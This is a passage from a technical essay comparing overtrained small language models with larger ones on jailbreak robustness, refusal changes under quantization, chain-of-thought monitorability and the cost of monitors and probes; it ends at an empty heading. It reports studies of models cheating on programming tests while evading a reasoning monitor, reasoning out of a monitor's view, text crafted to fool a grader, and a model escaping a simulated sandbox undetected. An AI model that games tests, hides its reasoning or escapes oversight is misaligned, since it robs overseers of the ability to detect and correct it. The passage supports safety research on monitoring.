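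They also trained the classifiers on examples of successful attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute in total because each example takes more compute to process. A small overtrained model might therefore need more safety examples but less compute to reach the same robustness. Larger models also resisted attacks better when the attacks appeared in a somewhat different part of the text than in training. No model reliably resisted attacks at the very beginning of the text.

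Results for chat models depend on the attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared three Qwen2.5 chat models and allowed up to ten attempts for each harmful request:

| Parameters | Success of a costly automated search | Success of ready-made prompt templates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 73% | 94% |

The automated search took 20 times as much compute to reach a 50 percent success rate on the largest model as on the smallest. Much of that increase comes from running a model 14 times the size. With templates, the largest model took only 2.8 times as much compute as the smallest.

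Other recent comparisons also suggest that model size has a limited effect. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) tested twelve models and found that larger ones complied with plain harmful requests much less often. Disguising the request multiplied the odds of success by roughly 6 to 18, with no clear difference between small and large models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models and found a negative correlation between size and attack success that could be due to chance. Attacks succeeded 62 percent of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model but only 31 percent against a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so how a developer trains a model can evidently matter more than a twofold difference in size.

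None of these studies compared models of different sizes and equal capability. If larger models resist better because they understand disguised requests better, an overtrained model of the same ability should do about as well, but it should do worse if the number of parameters matters in itself. Any difference is probably modest. The overtrained model in the equal-capability example is 2.9 times smaller than its counterpart. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model is 2.3 times smaller than the 7-billion one and did only 4 to 8 points worse, even though it is also less capable.

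### Refusals after quantization

Tests of safety behavior are inconsistent, unlike the studies of loss after quantization. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that earlier audits of compressed chat models disagree even on whether the effect on safety is positive or negative. *Silent Alarm* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier work as showing that compression can weaken a model's tendency to refuse or accidentally strengthen it.

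Averages can hide large changes in single models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often small models refused 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The average refusal rate was 18.6 percent at 16 bits and 19.1 percent at 4 bits. But at 4 bits the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both models are extremely overtrained, with 36,000 and 12,000 tokens per parameter if each trained on the Qwen2.5 family's full 18 trillion tokens, so a high ratio doesn't determine even the direction of the change.

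Individual answers can also change while a model's overall rate stays the same. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines a different kind of compression, which rounds a model's working memory of earlier tokens and leaves its parameters unchanged. The table gives the share of 320 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Before compression | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Original refusals lost at 4 bits |
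|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% | 20.2% |

When quantized to 4 bits, Mistral-7B complied with a fifth of the requests it had refused before. Its refusal rate fell by only about 2 percentage points because it also began refusing other requests. At 2 bits, all four models lost much of their tendency to refuse.

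One study reviewed in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* found that when parameters were rounded to 2 bits, safety failures were concentrated in the smallest models. Overtraining could explain this by making refusals fragile, since the smallest model in a family usually has the most training tokens per parameter. Small models could also have less capacity to spare. None of these tests compared versions of one model with different amounts of pretraining, so the link between overtraining and lost refusals after quantization is still an inference from the studies of general performance.

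## Is a smaller model easier to monitor at the same capability?

Developers watch for misbehavior partly by having a second model read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. This works only if the important reasoning appears in the text. In an OpenAI experiment, small models that reasoned at length were easier to monitor than larger models that reached the same scores with less reasoning. An overtrained model is also small for its capability, but that capability comes from extra pretraining text, which may reduce how much reasoning it has to write.

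### Why a smaller model might write more

A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can build on the results of the layers below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it produces the next token. In a standard model, results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of its input.

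Suppose a calculation has 200 steps that each need the previous result, and a layer can do at most one step. A model with 100 layers needs two passes and has to write down one intermediate result, while a model with 40 layers needs five passes and has to write down four. Real models don't divide their work this neatly, but a hard enough problem still forces a model to write something down, and a model with fewer layers has to do so on easier problems.

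Larger models usually also have wider layers, which do more computation in parallel, and they store more facts and shortcuts. A model that has stored the answer to part of a problem doesn't have to work it out in writing. So if two models are equally capable, we might expect the smaller one to put more of its reasoning into text.

For a mixture-of-experts model, this argument depends on the number of layers and active parameters, not on the total number of parameters.

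The argument shows only that some information has to pass through the text. The model might write it in a form that a monitor can't interpret, and a harmful act that takes little thought may need no written reasoning.

A smaller model may also be more likely to lose track of a long argument, or to write steps that have little effect on its answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested how much written reasoning affects the answers of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. They cut off the reasoning at successive points, let the model continue from each, and checked whether any stretch of text had clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. They found such a stretch in 42 percent of the 120-billion-parameter model's reasoning texts on hard science questions, and in 15 percent of the 20-billion-parameter model's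 reasoning texts on ethical judgments. These figures show that a long chain of thought can contain little that demonstrably affects the answer, but because the tasks were different, they don't show that the smaller model reasons less effectively in writing.

### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behavior changed. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a math problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor predicts a measurable property of the result, such as whether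 the model cheated on a programming task.

The score, called g-mean², is the product of two rates. The first is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the second is how often it leaves alone cases that don't. A monitor that flags 90 percent of the cheating and leaves alone 80 percent of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores at most 0.25.

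In the evaluations with hints, a model may give the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. If it gives that answer 20 percent of the time without the hint and 80 percent with it, the hint accounts for only about three-quarters of the hinted answers. The score adjusts for this, so it doesn't penalize a monitor for finding no trace of the hint in the other quarter.

By these measures, most of the reasoning models OpenAI tested were fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought was far more effective than reading only actions and answers. Scores were very low on Scruples, which tests whether reasoning about sycophancy shows up in the text.

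OpenAI later found a flaw in the scoring. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the original method kept every problem on which the hint seemed to have an effect. A hint with no real effect will seem to have one about half the time by chance. The new method splits both the 30 samples taken with the hint and the 30 taken without it into two parts. The first part must show an effect of more than 1.96 standard errors for the problem to be kept, and only the second part counts toward the score.

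The correction changed one of OpenAI's results. Models had seemed to become harder to monitor on a test of deliberate underperformance during a long reinforcement learning run. With the new method, too few problems with a real effect remained in the later stages to support any conclusion. Guan and colleagues don't revisit the comparison of model sizes, which used the original method. Noise could distort that comparison too if models of different sizes respond to hints at different rates.

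### Small models with longer reasoning

OpenAI tested the effect of size by training a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude. The models were deeper and wider at higher compute. Each model then received reinforcement learning on the same math, science and programming tasks.

OpenAI ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model writes before answering. It measured capability as the average pass rate on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and programming contests (Codeforces). It then interpolated between these levels to compare how easy the models were to monitor at equal capability.

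In general, a small model that reasoned at length could match the capability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. This supports the idea that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But OpenAI also found that models of any size are usually easier to monitor when they reason for longer, because a longer text gives the monitor more evidence. We therefore can't attribute the small models' advantage to size alone, since they also wrote more.

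Whether two models count as equally capable also depends on which abilities are tested. More reasoning can help a small model solve a math problem, but it hardly helped with obscure facts in Li's tests. A small model that matches a larger one on math and programming may still do much worse on questions that depend on stored knowledge, however long it reasons.

### The monitorability tax

Easier monitoring involves a tradeoff that OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. The summary uses the term both for the extra inference compute that a small model needs to reach the same capability and for the capability that an operator gives up by using a given amount of compute on a small model instead of on more reasoning from a large one. OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small and the gain in monitorability as large.

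The 190-billion-parameter compute-optimal model and the 65-billion-parameter overtrained model have the same predicted loss. If the larger model writes 2,000 tokens for an answer, the smaller one can write about 5,800 for the same compute. If the smaller model needs 10,000 tokens to be right as often, it uses about 1.7 times as much compute as the larger one, a tax of 70 percent. If an operator stops it at 5,800 tokens to avoid the extra compute, it will be right less often.

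If the smaller model needs fewer than 5,800 tokens, it requires no extra compute. But the user may still wait longer, because a model writes its tokens one after another. OpenAI's comparison doesn't account for waiting time.

An operator can also get more text out of a large model by asking it follow-up questions after it answers. OpenAI tried this with its models, asking, for example, whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. The questions generally made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had reasoned only briefly at first. The improvement came mostly from the new reasoning text and less from the answers to the questions. This method needs extra compute only when someone wants a closer look, so it may use less than having a small model reason at length every time. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

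### Does the result apply to overtrained models?

OpenAI trained each model in the family only once, so chance differences between training runs could affect the results. OpenAI says such differences may explain why the medium-sized model was noticeably off the trend. The capability tests were also close to the tasks used in reinforcement learning, and the tradeoff could differ on unfamiliar tasks.

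A more serious problem for studying overtraining is that model size and pretraining compute grew together. The summary doesn't give each model's parameter count or number of training tokens. If every model was compute-optimal, they all had nearly the same ratio of tokens to parameters, and the experiment didn't test overtraining. If every model was trained on the same text, the largest would have a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. The smallest would then be the most overtrained, but we couldn't separate the effect of its token-to-parameter ratio from the effect of its size.

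Overtrained models also catch up with larger ones in a different way from the small model in OpenAI's experiment. That model caught up by writing more reasoning, while an overtrained model does so by pretraining on more text. If the 65-billion-parameter model already performs as well as the 190-billion-parameter one at the same reasoning effort, it may not need to write more.

Training on more text doesn't add layers to a model, so an overtrained model still has to write down intermediate results when a problem has enough dependent steps. On easier problems, it may have learned shortcuts that let it skip steps that a less trained model of the same size would write out.

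### Size or loss?

OpenAI's later paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that this concern is realistic. It reports that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. OpenAI treats the ability to reason without written steps as an imperfect proxy for being hard to monitor, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

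Overtraining lowers perplexity without making the model larger. By the refitted loss law, a 65-billion-parameter model has a perplexity of 7.23 after 1.3 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal amount by the 20-token rule. After 26 trillion tokens, its perplexity is 6.87, the same as that of a compute-optimal model with 190 billion parameters. If perplexity alone determined how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, the overtrained model and the 190-billion-parameter model would be equally hard to monitor. If the number of layers and parameters also mattered, the overtrained model would be easier to monitor.

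draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity after pretraining and what the finished models can do without written reasoning. Such a correlation doesn't tell us whether perplexity or size is responsible, because larger models usually have lower perplexity too. Overtrained and compute-optimal models with equal perplexity would separate the two explanations.

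Equal perplexity doesn't guarantee equal capability either. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open-weight reasoning models released at different times. At a fixed perplexity, their capability rose about half as fast as that of the best open-weight models, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. Training after pretraining can therefore make up for a weaker pretrained model. If it does so by teaching the model to reason better in writing, the model might be easier to monitor, but a developer who relies on extra pretraining text has less reason to expect this.

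### What has happened to the newest models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

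One test measured how hard a math problem a model could solve without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. The best earlier model had reached only about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks and estimates the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning. Its rough outside estimate is 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

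Astra's architecture may be part of the reason. It is reportedly a looped model, which sends each token through some of the same layers several times. Looping adds dependent steps without adding parameters, so the estimate of 2N operations per token is too low, and a model with few parameters can still do a lot of work out of view. According to the commentary *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI links the change in Astra to greater capability. OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size or number of training tokens, so outsiders can't tell how much overtraining contributed.

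Newer models are also better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, though OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still described this ability as low in March 2026.

Monitors that read only a model's actions also miss more than they used to. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. In the least protected version of the sandbox, a pre-release copy of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of the runs it didn't refuse, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about one in six of all runs.

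This test depends on how well a model can hide what it does, and it gives no evidence that a smaller model of equal capability would be easier to catch. The monitor still caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI considers monitoring most useful when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. If smaller models are easier to monitor, the difference should be greatest on tasks that take long reasoning, because smaller models would have to write more on them.

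### Training can reduce or restore monitorability

A small model that makes up for its size by writing at length gives its operator a reason to shorten the text, since every token uses compute. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to reach correct answers with less reasoning, which cut its average reasoning on hard science questions from 71 sentences to 24. A judge model rated the reasoning for completeness and clarity on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

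They then tried to restore what was lost by rewarding reasoning that is informative about the answer. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought with an answer to each. The reward for one of them is

(1/answer length) × [ln(probability of the answer after its own reasoning) − ln(average probability of that answer after each chain of thought)]

If an answer is equally likely after every chain of thought, the reward is zero. If its probability is 0.8 after the chain of thought that produced it and 0.4 on average, the part in brackets is ln 2, or about 0.69. The method concentrates on the least informative chains of thought. It also limits how much the model can change which answers follow from a given text, because otherwise the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code.

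This training recovered 56 percent of the lost rating on the science questions and kept 80 percent of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent. The judge rated the text itself, so these figures don't directly measure whether a monitor catches more misbehavior.

Another experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows that small models can hide their reasoning too. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its chain of thought. The model cheated on 86 percent of the tasks, and the monitor caught only 1.4 percent of the cheating. After training with the new reward, the model cheated on 27 percent of the tasks, and the monitor caught 37 percent of the cheating and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the honest solutions. How a developer trains a model can therefore outweigh any monitoring advantage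 of small size.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests other training methods on models with 4, 9 and 24 billion parameters, using three monitors and twelve tasks. It compares each model with its own starting version, which can show whether training helps at several sizes but not whether a smaller model is easier to monitor than a larger one of equal capability. The largest model also comes from a different developer, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of size.

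### Reading a model's activations

A monitor can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Activations might reveal reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Arguments about whether they are easier or harder to interpret in an overtrained model are mostly theoretical.

According to the theory of superposition, a model represents each feature of its input, such as "this is about medicine", as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer that is 8,192 numbers wide has room for only 8,192 perpendicular directions. The model can represent many more features if the directions overlap slightly, but each active feature then adds a little noise to the readings of the others. If a smaller model has to represent as many features as a larger one, it has to pack them closer together, which should make them harder to separate.

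A rough calculation suggests that the difference is modest. Random directions in a space of width d typically overlap by about 1/√d. If the overtrained model with 65 billion parameters has the same proportions as the compute-optimal one with 190 billion, its layers are narrower by a factor of about 1.4 and the overlap is 19 percent greater. If the two models instead have the same number of layers, the overlap is 30 percent greater. Directions in trained models aren't random, and a small model may not represent rare features at all, so this calculation illustrates the theory but doesn't forecast the overlap in real models.

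The smaller model also has advantages for monitoring. It has fewer activations to record and analyze, and if it writes down more of its reasoning, an investigator can check the activations against the text.

Anwar and colleagues provide some evidence that simple methods work on a small model. They used a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by distilling a larger model into one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. If that base model was trained on the Qwen2.5 family's full 18 trillion tokens, it had well over 2,000 tokens per parameter. The researchers tested whether a monitor could predict from part of the chain of thought whether the model's answer would be unsafe. They compared a text monitor with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of safe answers and the percentage of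 unsafe answers that were predicted correctly. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Set of harmful requests | Text monitor, before training | Text monitor, after | Probe, before training | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 71.4% | 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 74.1% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 73.6% |

The probe did better than the text monitor on all three sets, and training the model to write more informative reasoning improved both. So a probe can get more information from a heavily overtrained small model's activations than this monitor gets from its text. But predicting a single yes-or-no property is much easier than working out a model's full reasoning, and the experiment did not compare the small model with a larger one of equal capability.

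## What does monitoring cost when the deployed model is small?

A separate monitor uses the same compute to read a text whichever model wrote it. If a developer replaces a large model with a smaller overtrained one, running the model takes less compute but monitoring it doesn't, so monitoring takes up a larger share of the total. Reading only suspicious text closely and reusing the deployed model's own activations remove most of this disadvantage. Developers can also overtrain the monitor.

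### The relative cost of a monitor

Processing one token takes about 2 operations per parameter. If a monitor with M parameters reads T_m tokens while a deployed model with N parameters processes T_d tokens, then

relative cost = (2M × T_m) / (2N × T_d) = (M/N) × (T_m/T_d)

Suppose a monitor with 8 billion parameters reads everything once, so that T_m equals T_d. It adds about 3 percent (8/290) to the compute of the 290-billion-parameter compute-optimal model, and about 12 percent (8/65) to that of the 65-billion-parameter overtrained model with the same training budget. For the 190-billion-parameter compute-optimal model that matches the overtrained model's predicted loss, it adds about 4 percent.

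The monitor uses 1.6 × 10^10 operations per token in all three cases, so a higher percentage doesn't mean that monitoring takes more compute. The 65-billion-parameter model and its monitor together use about a quarter of the compute that the 290-billion-parameter model uses without a monitor. The percentage matters if a developer limits monitoring to a fixed share of inference compute. A limit of 3 percent would allow an 8-billion-parameter monitor for the larger of these two models but only a 2-billion-parameter one for the smaller.

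The number of tokens a monitor reads can matter more than the monitor's size. If an agent works in 20 steps of equal length and the monitor rereads the whole record after each step, it reads 10.5 times as much text as the agent produced. The overhead for the 65-billion-parameter model then rises from 12 to 129 percent. Monitors can avoid this by storing their intermediate results for text they have already read. A small model that is easier to monitor because it reasons at greater length to match a larger one also gives the monitor more to read.

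### Reading costs less than writing

The formula counts every token the same, but a monitor mostly reads, while the deployed model also writes. Writing a token takes more chip time than reading one, because a model can read a whole prompt in one parallel pass, but when it writes, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. A server that writes many answers at once can spread the work of fetching the parameters across them. But as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains, the chip still has to reread each conversation's stored record separately.

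Busy servers read tokens moderately faster than they write them. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a report from the team behind the serving software SGLang, each server could read 52,300 tokens a second or write 22,300, a ratio of 2.3. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports a ratio of 2.9 on a different chip. On small local hardware, *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found that models that process both images and text took 11 to 39 times as long to write a token as to read one. The energy difference is smaller than the time difference because chips draw more power while reading, as *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains.

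To correct the formula, we can measure everything in units of the cost of reading one token, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does. Let writing a token cost w units. If the deployed model reads a prompt of P tokens and writes A tokens, and the monitor reads both and writes R tokens of its own reasoning, then

relative cost = (M/N) × (P + A + wR) / (P + wA)

The table applies this to the 8-billion-parameter monitor with w = 2.5.

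| Prompt | Answer | Monitor's reasoning | Added to 290 billion | Added to 65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 tokens | 1,000 | 0 | 2.4% | 10.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.5% | 15.8% |

Monitoring adds relatively little compute when the deployed model writes long chains of thought, and a lot when the monitor itself reasons at length. If w is the same for both deployed models, the overhead is still 4.5 times higher for the smaller one after the correction.

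### Ten samples for the price of one

A 7-billion-parameter model can write ten answers with the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one of the same length, so a monitor that reads every answer has ten times as much text to read. If each answer has 1,000 tokens, the deployed model uses 1.4 × 10^14 operations either way. An 8-billion-parameter monitor adds 11 percent to that if it reads one answer and 114 percent if it reads ten. Even if reading is 2.5 times cheaper than writing, the monitor adds about 5 percent for one answer and 46 percent for ten. Roberts and colleagues left this cost out of their case for repeated sampling.

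More answers also mean more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 9.6 percent chance of flagging at least one answer in a set of ten harmless ones. This needn't inconvenience the user, because the operator can drop any flagged answer and choose from the rest.

The operator could save compute by monitoring only the answer it selects. That may be enough when the attempts are plain text and nobody reads the rejected ones, but not for agents that run code or send messages, because a rejected attempt may already have done harm. The operator also loses evidence about the model. If the model tried to cheat in eight of ten attempts and the selected one was honest, the monitor would show no sign of a problem.

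Selection can also favor bad answers. Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly in 5 percent of its attempts and cheats its way past the tests in another 5 percent. If the operator keeps only the attempts that pass, half of them will be cheats. Sampling until the monitor approves an answer creates a similar problem. If every answer is harmful and the monitor misses 5 percent of them, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 40 percent.

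The monitor should also read the reasoning behind whichever answers it checks, since OpenAI's monitors did much worse when they saw only actions and final answers. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, also mention a few cases in OpenAI's training runs where text in a model's final response fooled the monitor. The text seemed designed to fool the model grading the response.

A compromise is to screen all ten answers with a check that uses very little compute, and run a stronger monitor on the selected answer and any others the check flags. Developers already use this two-stage approach for ordinary traffic.

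### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that look for harmful content, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that resisted attacks well but needed a lot of compute and refused too many harmless requests. According to Anthropic, the improved first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, while adding 23.7 percent to compute and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate for harmless queries. The same classifiers would add about 95 percent to the compute of a model that takes a quarter as much to run.

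Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper successor. They first replaced separate checks of prompts and answers with one classifier that reads both together, which was more robust but took more compute. They then put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cost of such a system is

total cost = first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost

where f is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. In their two-stage system, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. The total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second classifier on everything. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the deployed model's activations, which costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5 percent. The total falls to about 0.055, or an eighth as much.

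| System | Compute relative to the older system | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The reductions in compute are large and follow directly from the design. The vulnerability rates are less certain, because the four systems guarded different Claude models and the rates come from only 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks. Those counts are too small to rank the last three systems.

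The percentages in the table compare the systems with each other, so they don't show how much compute each adds to the deployed model. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1 percent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. For a model that takes 4.5 times less compute to run, the same system would add about 4.5 percent.

In the running example, an 8-billion-parameter second stage reads 5.5 percent of the traffic. If the flagged exchanges are of average length, it adds 0.15 percent to the inference compute of the 290-billion-parameter model and 0.7 percent to that of the 65-billion-parameter model, a difference that hardly matters.

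### Probes that reuse the model's activations

A probe takes little compute because it uses activations that the deployed model has already calculated. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. That adds less than a thousandth of one percent to the deployed model's compute. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes 8 billion operations per token. The probe's compute depends on the number and width of the deployed model's layers, so it falls when the deployed model gets smaller.

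Probes are also faster than separate classifiers. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), a probe that shared the deployed model's forward pass took about 4 milliseconds, while classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared probes with text monitors on responses from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. If that model trained on its family's full 18 trillion tokens, it saw about 560 tokens per parameter and was heavily overtrained. A specialized text monitor with 4 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.996 (1 is perfect) at telling harmful responses from safe ones, and the best probe reached 0.982. The text monitor added about 760,000 times as many operations as a probe that averages over a moving window of tokens, which they found had the best overall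 balance among the probes.

The monitors differ little in AUC but more in false alarms. Guan, Chen and Pan set each monitor's threshold to flag 5 percent of safe responses in a separate dataset. On the test data, the best probe caught 98.6 percent of harmful responses but flagged 19 percent of safe ones, while the text monitor caught 96.8 percent and flagged 5.6 percent. When the monitors had to raise an alarm while the response was still being written, the moving-window probe flagged fewer safe responses than the text monitor (1.7 percent versus 5.8 percent), though it also caught slightly fewer harmful ones.

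The savings in computation disappear if an operator has to compute the activations in a second model. In another test, Guan, Chen and Pan ran the probe by passing a 14-billion-parameter model's responses through the 32-billion-parameter one, which takes 2.3 times as many operations per token as the deployed model. Harmless fine-tuning had weakened the smaller model's refusals, and jailbreaks succeeded 50 percent of the time. But blocking the responses that the probe flagged reduced this to 4.2 percent, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8 to 12.4 percent.

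Google DeepMind found that a probe's design matters. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for requests to help with cyberattacks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the deployed model. They note that monitoring everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost, which matches the formula when M equals N. The table shows some of the monitors' error rates.

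| Monitor | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Improved probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

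The simple probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request barely changes the result in a prompt that may contain a million tokens of code. The improved probe uses the highest score from any short stretch of text, and it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model monitors. When Kramár and colleagues sent only uncertain cases to Flash, the cost was about a fiftieth of that of Flash alone and the overall error was lower, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

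Other results suggest that developers can monitor a model well using computation it already performs. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports preliminary tests in which probes on a 27-billion-parameter model outperformed several separate monitors. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) reused a small module that some models have to speed up text generation by guessing several tokens ahead. The module matched or beat specialized 8-billion-parameter models at classifying prompts in many languages.

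None of these studies compares probes on an overtrained model with probes on a larger model of equal ability. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that a probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the deployed model. If that share held at every size, a probe on the 65-billion-parameter model would match a 1.3-billion-parameter classifier, and one on the 290-billion-parameter model would match a 5.8-billion-parameter classifier. If a probe's quality depends instead on the deployed model's capability, overtraining would make up for some or all of the difference between the two probes.

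### How capable the monitor has to be

A cheap monitor is useful only if it can detect the behavior it is meant to catch. OpenAI tested monitors of different sizes, at several levels of reasoning effort, on GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and reasoning monitors did better when they reasoned for longer. In a second test, monitoring o4-mini, longer reasoning helped the monitor more when it could read the chain of thought than when it could see only actions and answers. All the monitors were OpenAI's own models, which may be unusually good at interpreting one another's reasoning.

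A larger model isn't always a better monitor. In Google DeepMind's tests, Flash outperformed the larger Pro at every level of cost. Pro raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks.

The gap in capability between the monitor and the model it watches also matters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this gap with Elo ratings, a system from chess. They took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. If an overseer has rating E_G and its opponent has E_H, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

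1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A player's chance of winning is one half when the ratings are equal and one in eleven when its rating is 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues had models play four games against each other and rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent in each game. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability. The table shows the success rates they calculated for an overseer whose general rating is 400 points lower than its opponent's.

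| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These figures assume the best possible chain of oversight, in which a weak model may oversee a somewhat stronger one that then oversees the next. Success generally falls further as the gap grows. The Debate result is also poor, since a judge would be right half the time by guessing.

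How quickly oversight fails depends on the task. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the overseers, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote altered programs that worked, though they were no better at hiding the changes. In Debate and Wargames, stronger overseers did better, while stronger opponents gained little. The games are simplified and the models played assigned roles, so the percentages aren't forecasts for real deployments.

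### Why the parameter ratio misleads

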